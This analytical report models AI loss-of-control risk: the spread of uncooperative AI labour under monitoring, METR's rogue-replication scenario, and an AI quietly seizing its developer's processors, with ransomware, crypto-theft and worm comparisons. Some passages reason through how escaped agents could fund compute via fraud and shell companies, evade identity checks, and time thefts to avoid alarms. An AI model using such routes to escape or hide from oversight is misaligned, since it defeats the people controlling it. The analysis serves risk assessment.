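The uncooperative share of AI labour rises from 5% to 25% even though leakage and propagation rates never change. At first, people do most of the work, and uncooperative AI supplies less than 1% of all labour, human and AI, so its ability to reproduce hardly matters. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated guide to the model, describes today's uncooperative behaviour as almost all leakage. In the equations, leakage accounts for nearly nine-tenths of uncooperative production at the start, before repair. Self-propagation becomes more important as AI takes over the work, and accounts for more than four-fifths by the time the share levels off.

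EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high-risk, though it admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The central run ends at 25%. The table shows the long-run share when one parameter changes and the others keep their central values. EleutherAI reports all the figures except those for a 3% and a 4% advantage, which come from solving the published equations.

| Change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
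|---|---|
| none | about 25% |
| half the leakage from cooperative AI | just under 10% |
| uncooperative systems propagate about 30% less well | just under 10% |
| three times the monitoring effort | just under 10% |
| six times the fix rate | just under 10% |
| only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself | about 1.5% |
| uncooperative systems propagate 3% better | about 35% |
| uncooperative systems propagate 4% better | 100% |

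Even an extremely high fix rate would, on its own, leave the share at about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not observed. Better monitoring lets them find more to fix, which is why a threefold increase in monitoring does as much as a sixfold increase in the fix rate. EleutherAI concludes that the world should invest roughly three times as much in safety as it does now.

With steady leakage, the uncooperative share of labour in the central run ends near 25% whether it starts at 1% or 5%. Starting lower only delays that outcome. The starting share matters more in the overtaking formula, where a smaller foothold needs more doublings to catch up.

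### How fast the failing runs cross 20%

The central run crosses the 10% line about 1.4 years after AI labour equals human labour, when AI labour is about ten times human labour, and takes more than five years from parity to pass 20%. EleutherAI also ran the model with hundreds of randomly drawn sets of values, and most of the failures came sooner than in the central run. Among the runs that ended above 20%, the median run crossed that level about 1.4 years after parity, the fastest quarter within about five months, and the slowest quarter after more than three years. A further 12% of the high-risk runs settled between 10% and 20%.

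Developers would usually see some of this happening, but the observed rate would understate it. In the central run, the true share rose fivefold, while the observed rate rose from 2.5% to about 8%. About 35% of the random runs stayed below the 10% line. Among runs whose observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI labour equalled human labour, 60% stayed below the line, compared with 29% of the rest. The same test separated the runs better when AI labour had reached five times human labour, with 79% and 22% staying below the line. But low observed misbehaviour is only mild evidence of safety and never proves it, because every safe run had an unsafe counterpart whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of its own indefinitely.

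A sudden failure would be easier to notice. In *AI 2027*, the leading developer's AI abruptly becomes hostile from one version to the next. EleutherAI models this as a jump in leakage to 0.9, so that nearly all cooperative effort goes wrong. Observed misbehaviour rises sharply and then falls, because the new uncooperative labour needs time to develop ways of hiding. The rise would warn the majority, but acting on the warning would take a lot of effort. With leakage that high, even multiplying both monitoring and the fix rate by thirty would leave the uncooperative share slightly above 10%.

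### How far to trust the numbers

The most doubtful assumption is that all misbehaviour propagates itself. A system that cheats on a coding task today does not usually cause its successors to cheat. In a companion essay, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, Johnston puts the current amount of self-propagation at "almost none". He expects it to increase, and treating all misbehaviour as self-propagating is a crude way to allow for that. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the long-run share is about 1.5% rather than 25%. Nobody knows the right fraction, and Johnston says he puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions.

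The 35% of runs that stayed safe depends partly on the range chosen for $k_{uu}$, so it should not be read as a probability either. EleutherAI drew $k_{uu}$ uniformly between 0.85 and 1.35, which gave uncooperative systems the advantage in 70% of the draws. That range excludes the 30% handicap that could make the central case safe by itself. A range centred on 1 would have produced more safe runs.

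On the other hand, constant rates probably make the model too optimistic. The uncooperative traits that spread best will make up more of the pool over time, raising its average propagation rate. The rates may also fluctuate as systems find new ways to spread and developers close them off. These fluctuations make the outcome worse overall because a bad period may end in permanent loss of control, while a good one gives little lasting protection. When EleutherAI added fluctuations of 40%, the proportion of safe runs fell from 35% to 27%, or to 20% if extreme swings were more common.

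The model also holds policy fixed. In this report's terms, the majority never raises its mobilised fraction, even when visible misbehaviour has tripled. Real developers could move people and computing power from building AI to repairing it, so the model may be too pessimistic about slow failures that leave time to react.

The model assumes that suppression never affects cooperative work by mistake, so it leaves out much of the harm suppression can do. Suppose that 5% of work is uncooperative, and that monitors catch half of it while wrongly flagging 1% of the cooperative work. More than a quarter of the flagged work would then be cooperative. Developers who blocked all of it would lose useful labour, including some that builds better monitors.

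EleutherAI considers the model valid only while the cooperative pool is much larger than the uncooperative one. The model sets no limit on containment capacity, so containment stays proportional even when there is far too much to repair. In the model, a large uncooperative pool also cannot attack the cooperative one. Both omissions make a high uncooperative share look more stable than it would be. The central run is therefore better evidence that the share would pass 10% than that it would stop at 25%.

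### Criticism and replies

A reader of Johnston's essay asked what should count as uncooperative. Johnston replied that the definition is partly a matter of choice, limited by what auditors can measure and what people can agree on. But he added that excluding a trait that undermines monitoring basically defeats the purpose of the project.

In reply to another of the reader's questions, Johnston conceded that he had assumed detectors do not become less precise over time. This weakens the model's one prediction for which EleutherAI found support, that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same old AI models. Anthropic's reports show that pattern, but a newer audit could also give worse scores because it raises more false alarms. Johnston suggested comparing the judgements of old and new detectors case by case to track real discoveries and false alarms separately.

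The hardest objection, which Johnston raises himself, is that an AI system might behave well in nearly every task while it waits for a rare chance to gain power without being caught. Such defectors would barely show up in a count of bad actions. Johnston replies that if only one piece of research in fifty is open to sabotage, defectors would struggle to stop the majority from inventing methods that expose them. If they were spreading deliberately, the majority's testers, with far more resources, would probably discover the technique they were using first. If they were becoming more common by accident, repeated audits of old models would keep turning up new misbehaviour for longer than before.

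Johnston calls these answers plausible but not airtight, and they all depend on the cooperative pool being far larger than the uncooperative one. They also work better against a slow increase in defectors than against a single decisive act, because auditors might not learn from an old model's records that it had been waiting for an opportunity until after it had found one.

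## Escaped AI agents living on fraud, and the record of ransomware gangs

In Johnston's model, the developer pays for the uncooperative AI's computers. An escaped system has to earn or steal its computing power, and it grows only if it has money left over to buy more. Its growth rate depends on how much crime pays, how much processors cost, and whether crime pays less or processors cost more as the system grows.

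METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI systems can do without human help, has worked on this problem since 2023. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR's original framework assessed whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. In November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes set out a fuller version for METR in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in which an AI system escapes or someone carelessly releases it. The system then earns money, rents or buys processors, and runs more copies of itself, which earn more money.

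Clymer, Wijk and Barnes estimated the income from *business email compromise*, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a supplier or an executive to get a company to send money to the wrong account. Agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could rent processors through shell companies to get past basic identity checks, or buy gaming graphics cards, which the researchers put at about a tenth of the computing power then used to run AI models. The researchers found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents.

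METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority than others. The general argument for doing so is that an agent that can support itself is still far from being able to take over. It no longer has its developer's data centres and must keep pace with the developer's newer models on a tiny fraction of the hardware. A misaligned system that stays inside the company might be able to do more harm with the access it already has.

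### How many processors the agents could get

In an online exchange about escaped AI agents living on fraud, a defender of the idea described how the agents might obtain hardware. They could recruit people to buy graphics cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries and set up fake AI start-ups. They could then split into dozens or hundreds of cells, so that discovering one would not expose the rest. Another participant had rented three servers the week before, each with eight high-end processors, without any identity check.

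The defender still claimed only that roughly human-level rogue agents might be hard to shut down completely, not that they could get 5% of the world's AI processors or compete with a well-funded legitimate company. The world could probably keep most of the processor supply away from them, and their position would get worse as manufacturers took more care over who received newer chips.

A critic in the same exchange thought it would be hard to stop the crimes but relatively easy to stop the agents from spending the proceeds on computing power. The reply was that governments would have to police everyone who rents or buys a standard eight-processor server, which seemed difficult. Both sides expected developers to outgrow the rogue agents unless something slowed the developers down. If governments halted AI development because it had become too dangerous, the legitimate side would stop growing,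 and the agents could start to gain on it. One participant guessed that having powerful AI systems at large might make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work.

### What has changed since 2024

When METR published its analysis, self-copying was still an obstacle for AI agents. As late as August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported that AI models could not reliably set up working copies of themselves and struggled when something went wrong. Agents have since copied themselves in controlled experiments, and the hardware is cheap to rent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) estimates that running one capable, freely downloadable model on two rented processors costs $5 to $8 an hour, and that smaller models cost $1 to $2 an hour.

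The same paper notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability to track. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the steps of replication separately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists tasks that include opening a cloud account, copying model weights past security measures, and faking a selfie and a matching identity document to fool a simple identity check. Income is the step with the least direct evidence, because researchers can't ethically let an agent defraud real people.

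Interest in this scenario revived after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes an agent that arranges to run on an outside company's hardware. The agent might pay for the service itself, or it might run without the knowledge of the people paying. It could then look for more machines or for money such as Bitcoin. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, replies that the Hugging Face break-in was negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. His objection concerns how the agents got out, and a negligent developer could still lose control of an agent that could support itself.

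### What fraud could pay for

Americans reported almost $3.05 billion in losses to business email compromise in 2025, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet. Five per cent of that is about $150 million, somewhat less than METR's estimate. The total covers only losses reported to the FBI, so actual losses are larger, but money launderers would also take a share of the proceeds.

At $5 to $8 an hour, $150 million a year would pay to run about 2,200 to 3,500 copies of the larger model around the clock. The same money would run 8,700 to 17,400 copies of the smaller models. Each copy can handle several tasks at once, so more agents could be at work. A stolen frontier model would cost much more to run. A participant in the online exchange guessed that it might need eight to twelve of the eight-processor servers. At the same rental prices, one such cluster would cost $1.4 million to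 $3.4 million a year, and $150 million would pay for 45 to 110 of them.

A single escaped agent could grow to more than 3,000 copies in just under a year. A copy running on two rented processors costs roughly $3,700 to $5,800 a month. If each copy earns twice that, it can pay for itself and one more, so the population doubles every month. Beyond that number, the agents would have to find new victims or take business from other criminals.

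Larger fraud markets exist. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $8.6 billion in losses to investment scams in 2025 and $2.1 billion to fake technical support. Losses to all cyber-enabled fraud were $17.7 billion, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). The FBI also counted AI-related scams separately for the first time, recording 22,364 complaints and losses of almost $893 million, equal to about 5% of the total for cyber-enabled fraud. Escaped agents would therefore be competing with human criminals who already use AI.

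### A forecast of 100,000 rogue instances

In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an alternative scenario inspired by *AI 2027*, a company openly releases a capable model in mid-2026, and people send out copies with start-up money and instructions to multiply. By November 2026, about 100,000 instances are running worldwide. Around 70% of them mainly earn money, 20% wage cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous aims and 3% try to cause destruction. Governments target the destructive ones first. By April 2027, the population reaches about a million.

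By the end of November 2026, there was no publicly known case resembling an escaped AI agent living on fraud. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguished full escape, which it called "hypothetical but perhaps nearby", from breaking into outside systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which had happened. Most of the year's incidents took place in deliberately difficult security tests, according to *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026). *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) traced the headlines to a containment failure, misconfigured tests, misplaced trust in the host computer and a controlled study. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* found no evidence that malicious AI had caused the November outages at Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the US aviation regulator.

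A hidden population is possible, since agents that only want money would try to look like ordinary fraudsters. But 100,000 of them would be hard to hide, because running that many copies of the larger model costs $4.4 billion to $7 billion a year, more than all reported losses to business email compromise. Even the smaller models would cost $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year, one to two times what the world's ransomware gangs take in. A population of a few hundred would be much harder to rule out.

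The scenario expects growth to slow at a "saturation" point, beyond which bottlenecks make further increases difficult. Its author comments that the more capable rogue models would be too large for more than a few million instances to run. The forecast failed before that stage, because no self-supporting population is known to have started.

### How growth depends on size

The overtaking formula assumed that a foothold's percentage growth rate never changes. A simple way to relax that assumption is

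$$\frac{dX}{dt} = aX^b$$

where $X$ is the size of the foothold, $a$ sets the overall speed and $b$ measures returns to scale. Dividing both sides by $X$ gives the percentage growth rate, $aX^{b-1}$. Returns are diminishing if $b$ is below 1 and increasing if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the foothold grows exponentially.

After the foothold grows a hundredfold, its percentage growth rate is $100^{b-1}$ times its initial rate. The table assumes the foothold would double every month if it kept growing at that initial rate.

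| $b$ | Growth rate after hundredfold growth | Months to grow 100-fold | Months to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | a tenth of the initial rate | 26 | 286 |
| 1 | unchanged | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 times the initial rate | 4.3 | 6.1 |

A foothold of 0.01% must grow 10,000-fold to match the size of a majority that doesn't grow. That takes just over a year at $b = 1$ and nearly 24 years at $b = 0.5$. At $b = 1.2$ the formula gives an infinite size after 7.2 months, so something else must stop the growth before then.

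With diminishing returns, the majority may stay ahead without removing anything. Suppose the majority doubles every year, while a foothold with $b = 0.5$ initially doubles every month. After about 32 months, the foothold has grown 144-fold and its growth rate has fallen to the majority's. The majority has grown about sixfold by then, so the rogue share peaks at roughly 23 times its starting value. A share of 0.01% would rise to 0.23% and then decline.

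### Evidence on each side

Fraud seems to have diminishing returns. The FBI's annual totals for business email compromise stayed between $2.7 billion and $2.9 billion in the three years before 2025, even though the tools for writing convincing emails became much better. A small group of agents can pick the easiest victims, but as it grows it has to approach companies that are harder to fool, and its own scams make everyone more suspicious.

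Rogue agents also become more visible as their labour grows, and the critic in the online exchange argued that this makes them easier to shut down. The cells their defender described would weaken this effect, because each could stay small, but they would have to duplicate work and could share less of what they learned. Supplier checks probably lower $b$ too. An agent that can fool one simple identity check may be able to rent one server, but to rent a thousand it would need either many false identities or a single account large enough to attract attention.

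Specialisation, by contrast, tends to favour bigger groups, because they can have some members work only on writing software, finding victims or moving money. Specialised criminal services have grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language laundering networks went from a handful of active digital wallets a few years ago to nearly 1,800 in 2025, and handled $16.1 billion that year. An analyst at Chainalysis, the firm that traced the money, called them "groups that are growing exponentially". But exponential growth corresponds to $b = 1$, and the growth of launderers does not show that their clients are growing as fast. Specialists for hire may even reduce the advantage of size, because a small gang can buy the same service as a large one.

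Better tools are the strongest reason to expect $b$ to exceed 1. Once one agent writes a new hacking program, every copy can use it, so a larger population can spend a smaller share of its earnings on developing tools. Human gangs share tools too, but an AI system could in principle also improve its own skills and pass those on. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* limits such improvement in its early rogue systems to extra training and better supporting software. On this evidence, $b$ could be near or above 1 while a foothold is too small to affect its markets, but would fall below 1 once the foothold lived mainly on fraud and made up a noticeable part of the fraud trade.

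### Where one gang's money went

Human ransomware gangs have carried out much of METR's chain for years. They encrypt a victim's files, demand payment for the key, and can use the money to mount more attacks. Conti, one of the largest, is unusually well documented because a Ukrainian security researcher leaked its internal messages in February 2022, after Russia's invasion. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) used the leak to match more than 600 Bitcoin addresses to the gang's salaries, expenses and ransoms.

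They traced $77.9 million in ransom payments to Conti and another $26.5 million to Ryuk, an earlier operation by the same group, whose leftover money helped fund Conti. They also found $31.2 million in expenses, of which at least $21.9 million was salary. Reimbursements, mostly for tools and services, came to $3.8 million, and another $5.4 million went to addresses used for both salaries and reimbursements. Tools and services therefore made up roughly an eighth to three-tenths of the spending.

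Gray and colleagues point out that Conti's income was more than double its expenses, but much of that income went to affiliates, the partners who carried out the attacks. Where a payment was visibly split, Conti's core team most often kept 20%. At that rate it would have kept less than $16 million of the traced ransoms, about half of what it spent. Untraced ransoms and money left over from Ryuk must have covered the rest. Chainalysis found $180 million in Conti proceeds for 2021 alone, and 20% of that is $36 million. On either figure, the core team had much less to reinvest than the difference between Conti's total income and its expenses.

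Conti's leaders also took money out. Addresses claimed by one manager received $1.2 million, and those claimed by another received $470,000. An AI system that aimed only at growth would not have these expenses. It would also pay no salaries, but this advantage is limited because running a model can cost more than employing a person. One Conti manager's monthly budget listed 81 people costing $146,294, or about $1,800 each. That is less than half the monthly cost of running one copy of the larger model on two rented processors, though more than the cost of running a smaller model. The AI system would gain only if a copy did considerably more work than a junior programmer on Conti's payroll, which may be possible because a copy works all day and can handle several tasks at once.

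### Whether ransomware income compounded

Ransomware income grew very fast and then levelled off. Gray and colleagues cite a study that traced only $13 million in payments between 2013 and 2017, while Chainalysis's first count for 2021 alone exceeded $600 million. The early study caught only part of the total, so the true growth was less extreme, but income must have doubled several times. If it had kept doubling every year from $600 million, it would have reached $9.6 billion in 2025, but Chainalysis tracked about $820 million that year, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Chainalysis expects later discoveries to raise the 2025 total to $900 million, which would still be somewhat below the revised totals for 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

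The 8% decline in that title comes from comparing an early count for 2025 with a revised count for 2024. The first count for 2024 was $813 million, so income was flat when first counts are compared. Claimed attacks rose by 50%, so income per claimed attack fell by about a third. Gangs can exaggerate their claims, but this is the most direct evidence that extra effort brought diminishing returns.

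The main reason was that a smaller share of victims paid. The proportion was 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023 and 63.8% in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, and The Record gives 28% for 2025. Given the rise in attacks, these figures imply that about a third fewer victims paid in 2025 than in 2024. The gangs made up most of the loss by charging more, and the median payment rose from about $13,000 to nearly $60,000.

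Police also reduced the gangs' income. In February 2024 an international operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency seized the servers and website of LockBit, then the most prolific ransomware gang. LockBit opened a new site within a week, but Chainalysis estimated that payments to it fell by about 79% in the second half of the year. Payments to all gangs fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $892 million in 2024.

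The operation crippled LockBit but didn't reduce the number of attacks for long, and that number reached a record in 2025. Gang members can regroup after a takedown. When the authorities took down a criminal group called Dyre in 2015, members moved to a new group, Trickbot, whose members later worked with Conti. Each police operation takes months of skilled work and removes one gang, so this kind of containment is capacity-limited. Refusal to pay comes closer to proportional containment because every new attack reaches a victim who can refuse, and the number of refusals rises with the number of attacks without any central effort.

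Victims could refuse to pay an AI system as freely as they can refuse a gang, and the AI would depend on the same financial system. More than 90% of the payments that Gray and colleagues traced came from two sources, the US exchange Gemini and one unidentified cluster of addresses, so a few companies could have blocked most of the money. But an AI system has no members who could be arrested or who might leak its messages because they disagreed about a war. It could also switch to another kind of fraud faster than a gang can retrain its staff.

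The slow official response is a worse sign for the majority. Conti appeared around March 2020. The US government offered a $10 million reward for information on its members 26 months later, and the United States and Britain sanctioned seven people from the wider group nine months after that. Ransomware was growing slowly enough by then that the delay was tolerable. If its markets were large enough, a foothold that doubled every month would grow from one copy to about 67 million in the 26 months before the reward was announced. Fraud markets are too small for that, and 5% of business email fraud could pay for far fewer than a thousandth of those copies. To grow much beyond what fraud could pay for, the agents would need cheaper computing power, hijacked machines or one very large theft.

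## The Bybit theft and other single compromises

On 21 February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. That was ten times the yearly income estimated above for escaped agents living on fraud, and nearly twice what the world's ransomware gangs collected in 2025. The coins came from a single wallet, an account that anyone with the right digital keys can empty. Several people at Bybit had to approve each transfer out of it, but they all relied on one outside supplier's software to see what they were approving. The hackers tampered with that software so that staff gave away control of the wallet while approving what looked like a routine transfer. More approvers would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same false transfer details.

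Bybit disclosed the theft the same day. Five days later, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI blamed a North Korean operation it calls TraderTraitor and asked companies to help block the funds. By then the thieves were swapping the stolen ether for bitcoin and spreading the proceeds over thousands of addresses.

Cryptocurrency moves on public ledgers, so investigators can follow stolen coins until the thieves break the trail, often with services that mix many people's coins together. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, published regular counts, which the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported. On 4 March, 77% of the money was traceable, 20% had "gone dark" and 3% was frozen. By 20 March the dark portion had fallen to 7.6%, presumably because investigators had picked up some of the lost trails. By 21 April it had risen to 27.6%, and only 3.8% was frozen.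 The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit’s $1.5 Billion Hack* reported a later count from Bybit's bounty website, in which more than $868 million had gone dark.

### How much time a jump saves

A single successful act that multiplies a foothold by a factor $J$ replaces $\log_2 J$ doublings, so a hundredfold gain replaces about 6.6. A foothold that doubles every six months would need about 3.3 years to grow that much, while one that doubles every month would need less than seven months. Such jumps therefore save the most time for footholds that grow slowly.

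Jumps save even more time when returns to scale are diminishing. In the earlier example with $b = 0.5$, a foothold that began by doubling monthly took 26 months to grow a hundredfold. A jump can also give such a foothold a larger share than it would ever reach by gradual growth. When the majority doubled every year, a share of 0.01% peaked at 0.23%, but a thousandfold jump at the start would raise it to about 9%. The share would then fall, because the enlarged foothold would grow more slowly than the majority, but it would stay above 0.23% for years.

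A sudden jump in the foothold's size also shortens the time the majority has to start an effective response. Against a foothold of 0.01% that doubles monthly, a majority that mobilises 1% of its resources has 7.2 months to start. If the foothold grows a hundredfold on the first day, the majority has about two weeks. The formula for the deadline depends on the ratio of mobilised resources to the foothold's size, so the majority can cancel a hundredfold jump only by mobilising a hundred times as much. A majority that had been using 0.1% of its resources could conceivably do that, but one already using 1% would need everything it has.

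### Why average growth rates mislead

Most of North Korea's income from cryptocurrency theft comes from a few large thefts. In *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counts 100 incidents between 2017 and October 2026. Five of them account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion, and the other 95 averaged about $39 million each. In the largest, on 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange by trading volume. Most of the money left the exchange in about 20 minutes, and the theft nearly doubled the total North Korea had stolen over almost a decade.

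A random sample of ten of the 100 incidents would have a 58% chance of missing all five of the largest. Short periods can mislead in the same way. TRM Labs attributed about $643 million in thefts to North Korea for the first half of 2026, down more than 60% from roughly $1.7 billion a year earlier, according to CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). By the end of October, however, the year's total had reached $7.4 billion.

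The number of attacks is also a poor guide to how much is stolen. North Korean hackers stole just over $2 billion in 2025, 51% more than in 2024, in 74% fewer known attacks, according to Chainalysis figures in PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026). About three-quarters of the 2025 total came from the Bybit theft.

Suppose a foothold stays the same size for 35 months and grows a hundredfold in the 36th. Its average doubling time over the three years is 5.4 months, although it never grew at that rate. A defender who measured it at any time in the first 35 months would have seen no growth, and the average would not help predict the next three years. Defenders would learn more by estimating how often the foothold attempts something big, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much a success would bring.

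The North Korean record also gives little reason to think that one jump leads to another. North Korea's takings fell in the year after the Bybit theft, until the Binance theft, and a US official quoted in The Korea Times' *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen* (2026) said that the country spends the money on its government and weapons programme. A rogue AI could instead spend everything on growth, to the extent that suppliers' checks allowed it to buy computing power.

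### Nominal and usable gains

A thief's *nominal* gain is everything taken, and the *usable* gain is the part the thief can spend. The two were very different for Ilya Lichtenstein, who stole 119,754 bitcoins from Bitfinex, another exchange, in August 2016. The coins were then worth about $71 million. By February 2022 a rise in the price of bitcoin had made them worth about $4.5 billion, equivalent to doubling in value every eleven months. Yet he had moved only about 25,000 of them out of the original wallet for laundering. He kept the keys to the rest in a file in an online account. Federal agents got into the file and seized more than 94,000 coins, worth about $3.6 billion.

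If the majority freezes or seizes a fraction $f$ of a large gain, it takes away $\log_2\frac{1}{1-f}$ doublings. Freezing half takes away one doubling, and undoing a hundredfold jump would require freezing 99%. The table applies this to four thefts. It includes the 2026 theft from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency finance platform, because crypto.news (2026) reports both that about $71 million was frozen and that most of the rest was moved through privacy tools.

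| Theft | Amount taken | Frozen or seized | Doublings taken away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitfinex, 2016 | 119,754 bitcoins | 79% | 2.2 |
| Bybit, 2025 | about $1.5 billion | 4% | 0.1 |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | $292 million | 24% | 0.4 |
| Binance, 2026 | about $6.4 billion | 44% | 0.8 |

By this measure even the response to the Binance theft, which froze some $2.85 billion, cost the thieves less than one doubling.

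A much larger share of the stolen funds was frozen after the Binance theft than after Bybit, mostly because of what the thieves took. More than half of the Binance haul was in stablecoins, digital coins tied to an ordinary currency, whose issuers can freeze them, while bitcoin and ether have no issuer. The tracing firm Elliptic gives this explanation, according to Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*. An issuer can have nearly complete control over its coins. In December 2026 an administrator moved $27.8 million of the frozen coins to another wallet without the thieves' cooperation, as Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* reports.

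The Binance thieves knew they had little time. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) puts the first withdrawals at about 4:20 in the afternoon and the first freezes at 5:14. In between, the thieves swapped $325 million in stablecoins for ether worth $285 million, losing 12% in their hurry. Elliptic estimates that they exchanged about $786 million in stablecoins in total before the freezes stopped them, a little under a quarter of the stablecoins they had taken.

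Stolen coins are hard to spend even when nobody has frozen them. A week after the Binance theft, Elliptic thought the thieves had probably turned only a "negligible amount" into cash, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). The Bybit thieves laundered the ether in ten days but took several months to cash out, because they had to use exchanges or private brokers, where investigators can trace and block the money. The table therefore overstates how much the thieves could use at first.

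A rogue AI would face the same bottleneck, and better automation would do little to remove it. Ordinary software was enough for the Binance thieves to create a new wallet about every 30 seconds and make a transaction every ten, and Elliptic saw no sign of an AI agent making decisions. An AI system might avoid the brokers by renting servers from companies that accept cryptocurrency, but a company that took payment from a listed address would risk having its own money frozen.

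### The response to a large theft

Large thefts draw attention that small frauds do not. The US government took 26 months to offer a reward for information on Conti's members, but the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within ten days (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). On 18 November a court in Abu Dhabi issued a worldwide freezing order covering about 26,000 addresses, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Five days later, US prosecutors announced a suit for permanent ownership of $1.1 billion of the stolen coins (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). Binance restricted withdrawals and lifted the last restrictions on 26 November, four weeks after the attack.

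The detection lag was short only if measured from when the money moved. Binance's own account, summarised by The Block, describes an attack that took months. The hackers used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool, and compromised the company's internal AI tooling to reach the systems that authorise transfers. During those months they had access but had not yet taken any money, so the size of their foothold would have given little warning.

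A patient rogue AI would therefore have reason to avoid medium-sized thefts. Tripling its resources would save it about 1.6 doublings, but if the alarm made the majority mobilise ten times as much, the majority would gain 3.3 doublings' worth of time, and the AI would have been better off growing quietly. A thousandfold jump would save it ten doublings, which could easily justify the exposure if most of the gain was usable.

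### Taking over a developer's computers

An AI system inside the company that built it might gain the most hardware by taking over the company's own processors. If the developer has a million of them and the system secretly gains control of 1%, it would have 10,000 without deceiving victims or paying rent. That is 5,000 times as many as an escaped copy on two rented processors would have, or more than twelve doublings. The $150 million a year that escaped agents might earn from business email fraud would rent roughly 4,300 to 6,800 processors at the prices given earlier. With 10% of the developer's processors, the system would have about 15 to 23 times as many as the fraud could pay for.

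The cryptocurrency thefts give only indirect evidence of how likely this is, because none of them involved an AI system seizing a developer's machines. They do show that companies with billions of dollars at stake can depend on a few systems whose failure exposes almost everything. In the first half of 2026, compromises of infrastructure and operations made up about 15% of the hacks that TRM Labs counted but 76% of the losses, CoinGeek reports. A model working as an engineer inside an AI company could also start with some of the access that the Binance hackers spent months getting. But those hackers only had to authorise irreversible transfers, while a system that took over processors would have to keep control of them day after day as the company's staff used and inspected the same fleet. METR's findings on unauthorised deployments inside AI companies, discussed below with the attack on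 Hugging Face, are more direct evidence.

Captured processors resemble stablecoins in that their owner can take them back. The developer can cut the power or wipe the machines, and the AI cannot move them elsewhere. Unlike stolen coins, they are useful immediately. Ten thousand processors would do 7.2 million processor-hours of work in 30 days, worth $18 million to $29 million at rental prices, and shutting them down afterwards would not undo that work. The AI might have used it to find security flaws, write better hacking tools or train a successor. If the AI had also sent copies of its weights to outside machines, those copies would be like bitcoin, which has no issuer that can freeze it.

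How long the system could keep the processors would depend partly on how many it took. The developer might mistake a loss of 1% of its processors for faulty hardware or a badly written job, but a loss of 30% would disrupt its work and prompt an investigation. The developer could then shut down the whole fleet, at great expense, or try to find the affected machines while the rest kept running.

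## Computer worms, from Slammer to AI-driven worms

An escaped AI system could also take over other people's computers and use each one to break into the next. A program that copies itself across a network on its own like this is called a *worm*. Worms have grown far faster than any fraud gang. In 2003, the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, yet Slammer gave nobody lasting power. Whether a worm driven by an AI model would give anyone lasting power depends on which of the earlier worms' limits it escapes.

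### Growth and saturation

Code Red infected Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Each infected server tried internet addresses at random and copied itself to any machine it found with the same flaw. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, described its spread with one equation. If $a$ is the fraction of vulnerable machines that already carry the worm, and $K$ is the number of new machines that each copy finds per hour at the start, then

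$$\frac{da}{dt} = Ka(1-a)$$

This is the *logistic equation*, which also describes simple epidemics. While $a$ is small, the worm grows almost exponentially and doubles every $\ln 2/K$ hours. Once half of the vulnerable machines carry the worm, half of those that a copy finds are already taken, so each copy gains new ones at half the original rate. Growth stops when no vulnerable machines remain. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

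$$a = \frac{e^{K(t-T)}}{1+e^{K(t-T)}}$$

where $T$ is the time at which the worm reaches half of the vulnerable machines. A $K$ of 1.8 fitted Code Red's main outbreak. At that rate, a worm goes from 1% of the vulnerable machines to 50% in about two and a half hours, and to 99% in another two and a half.

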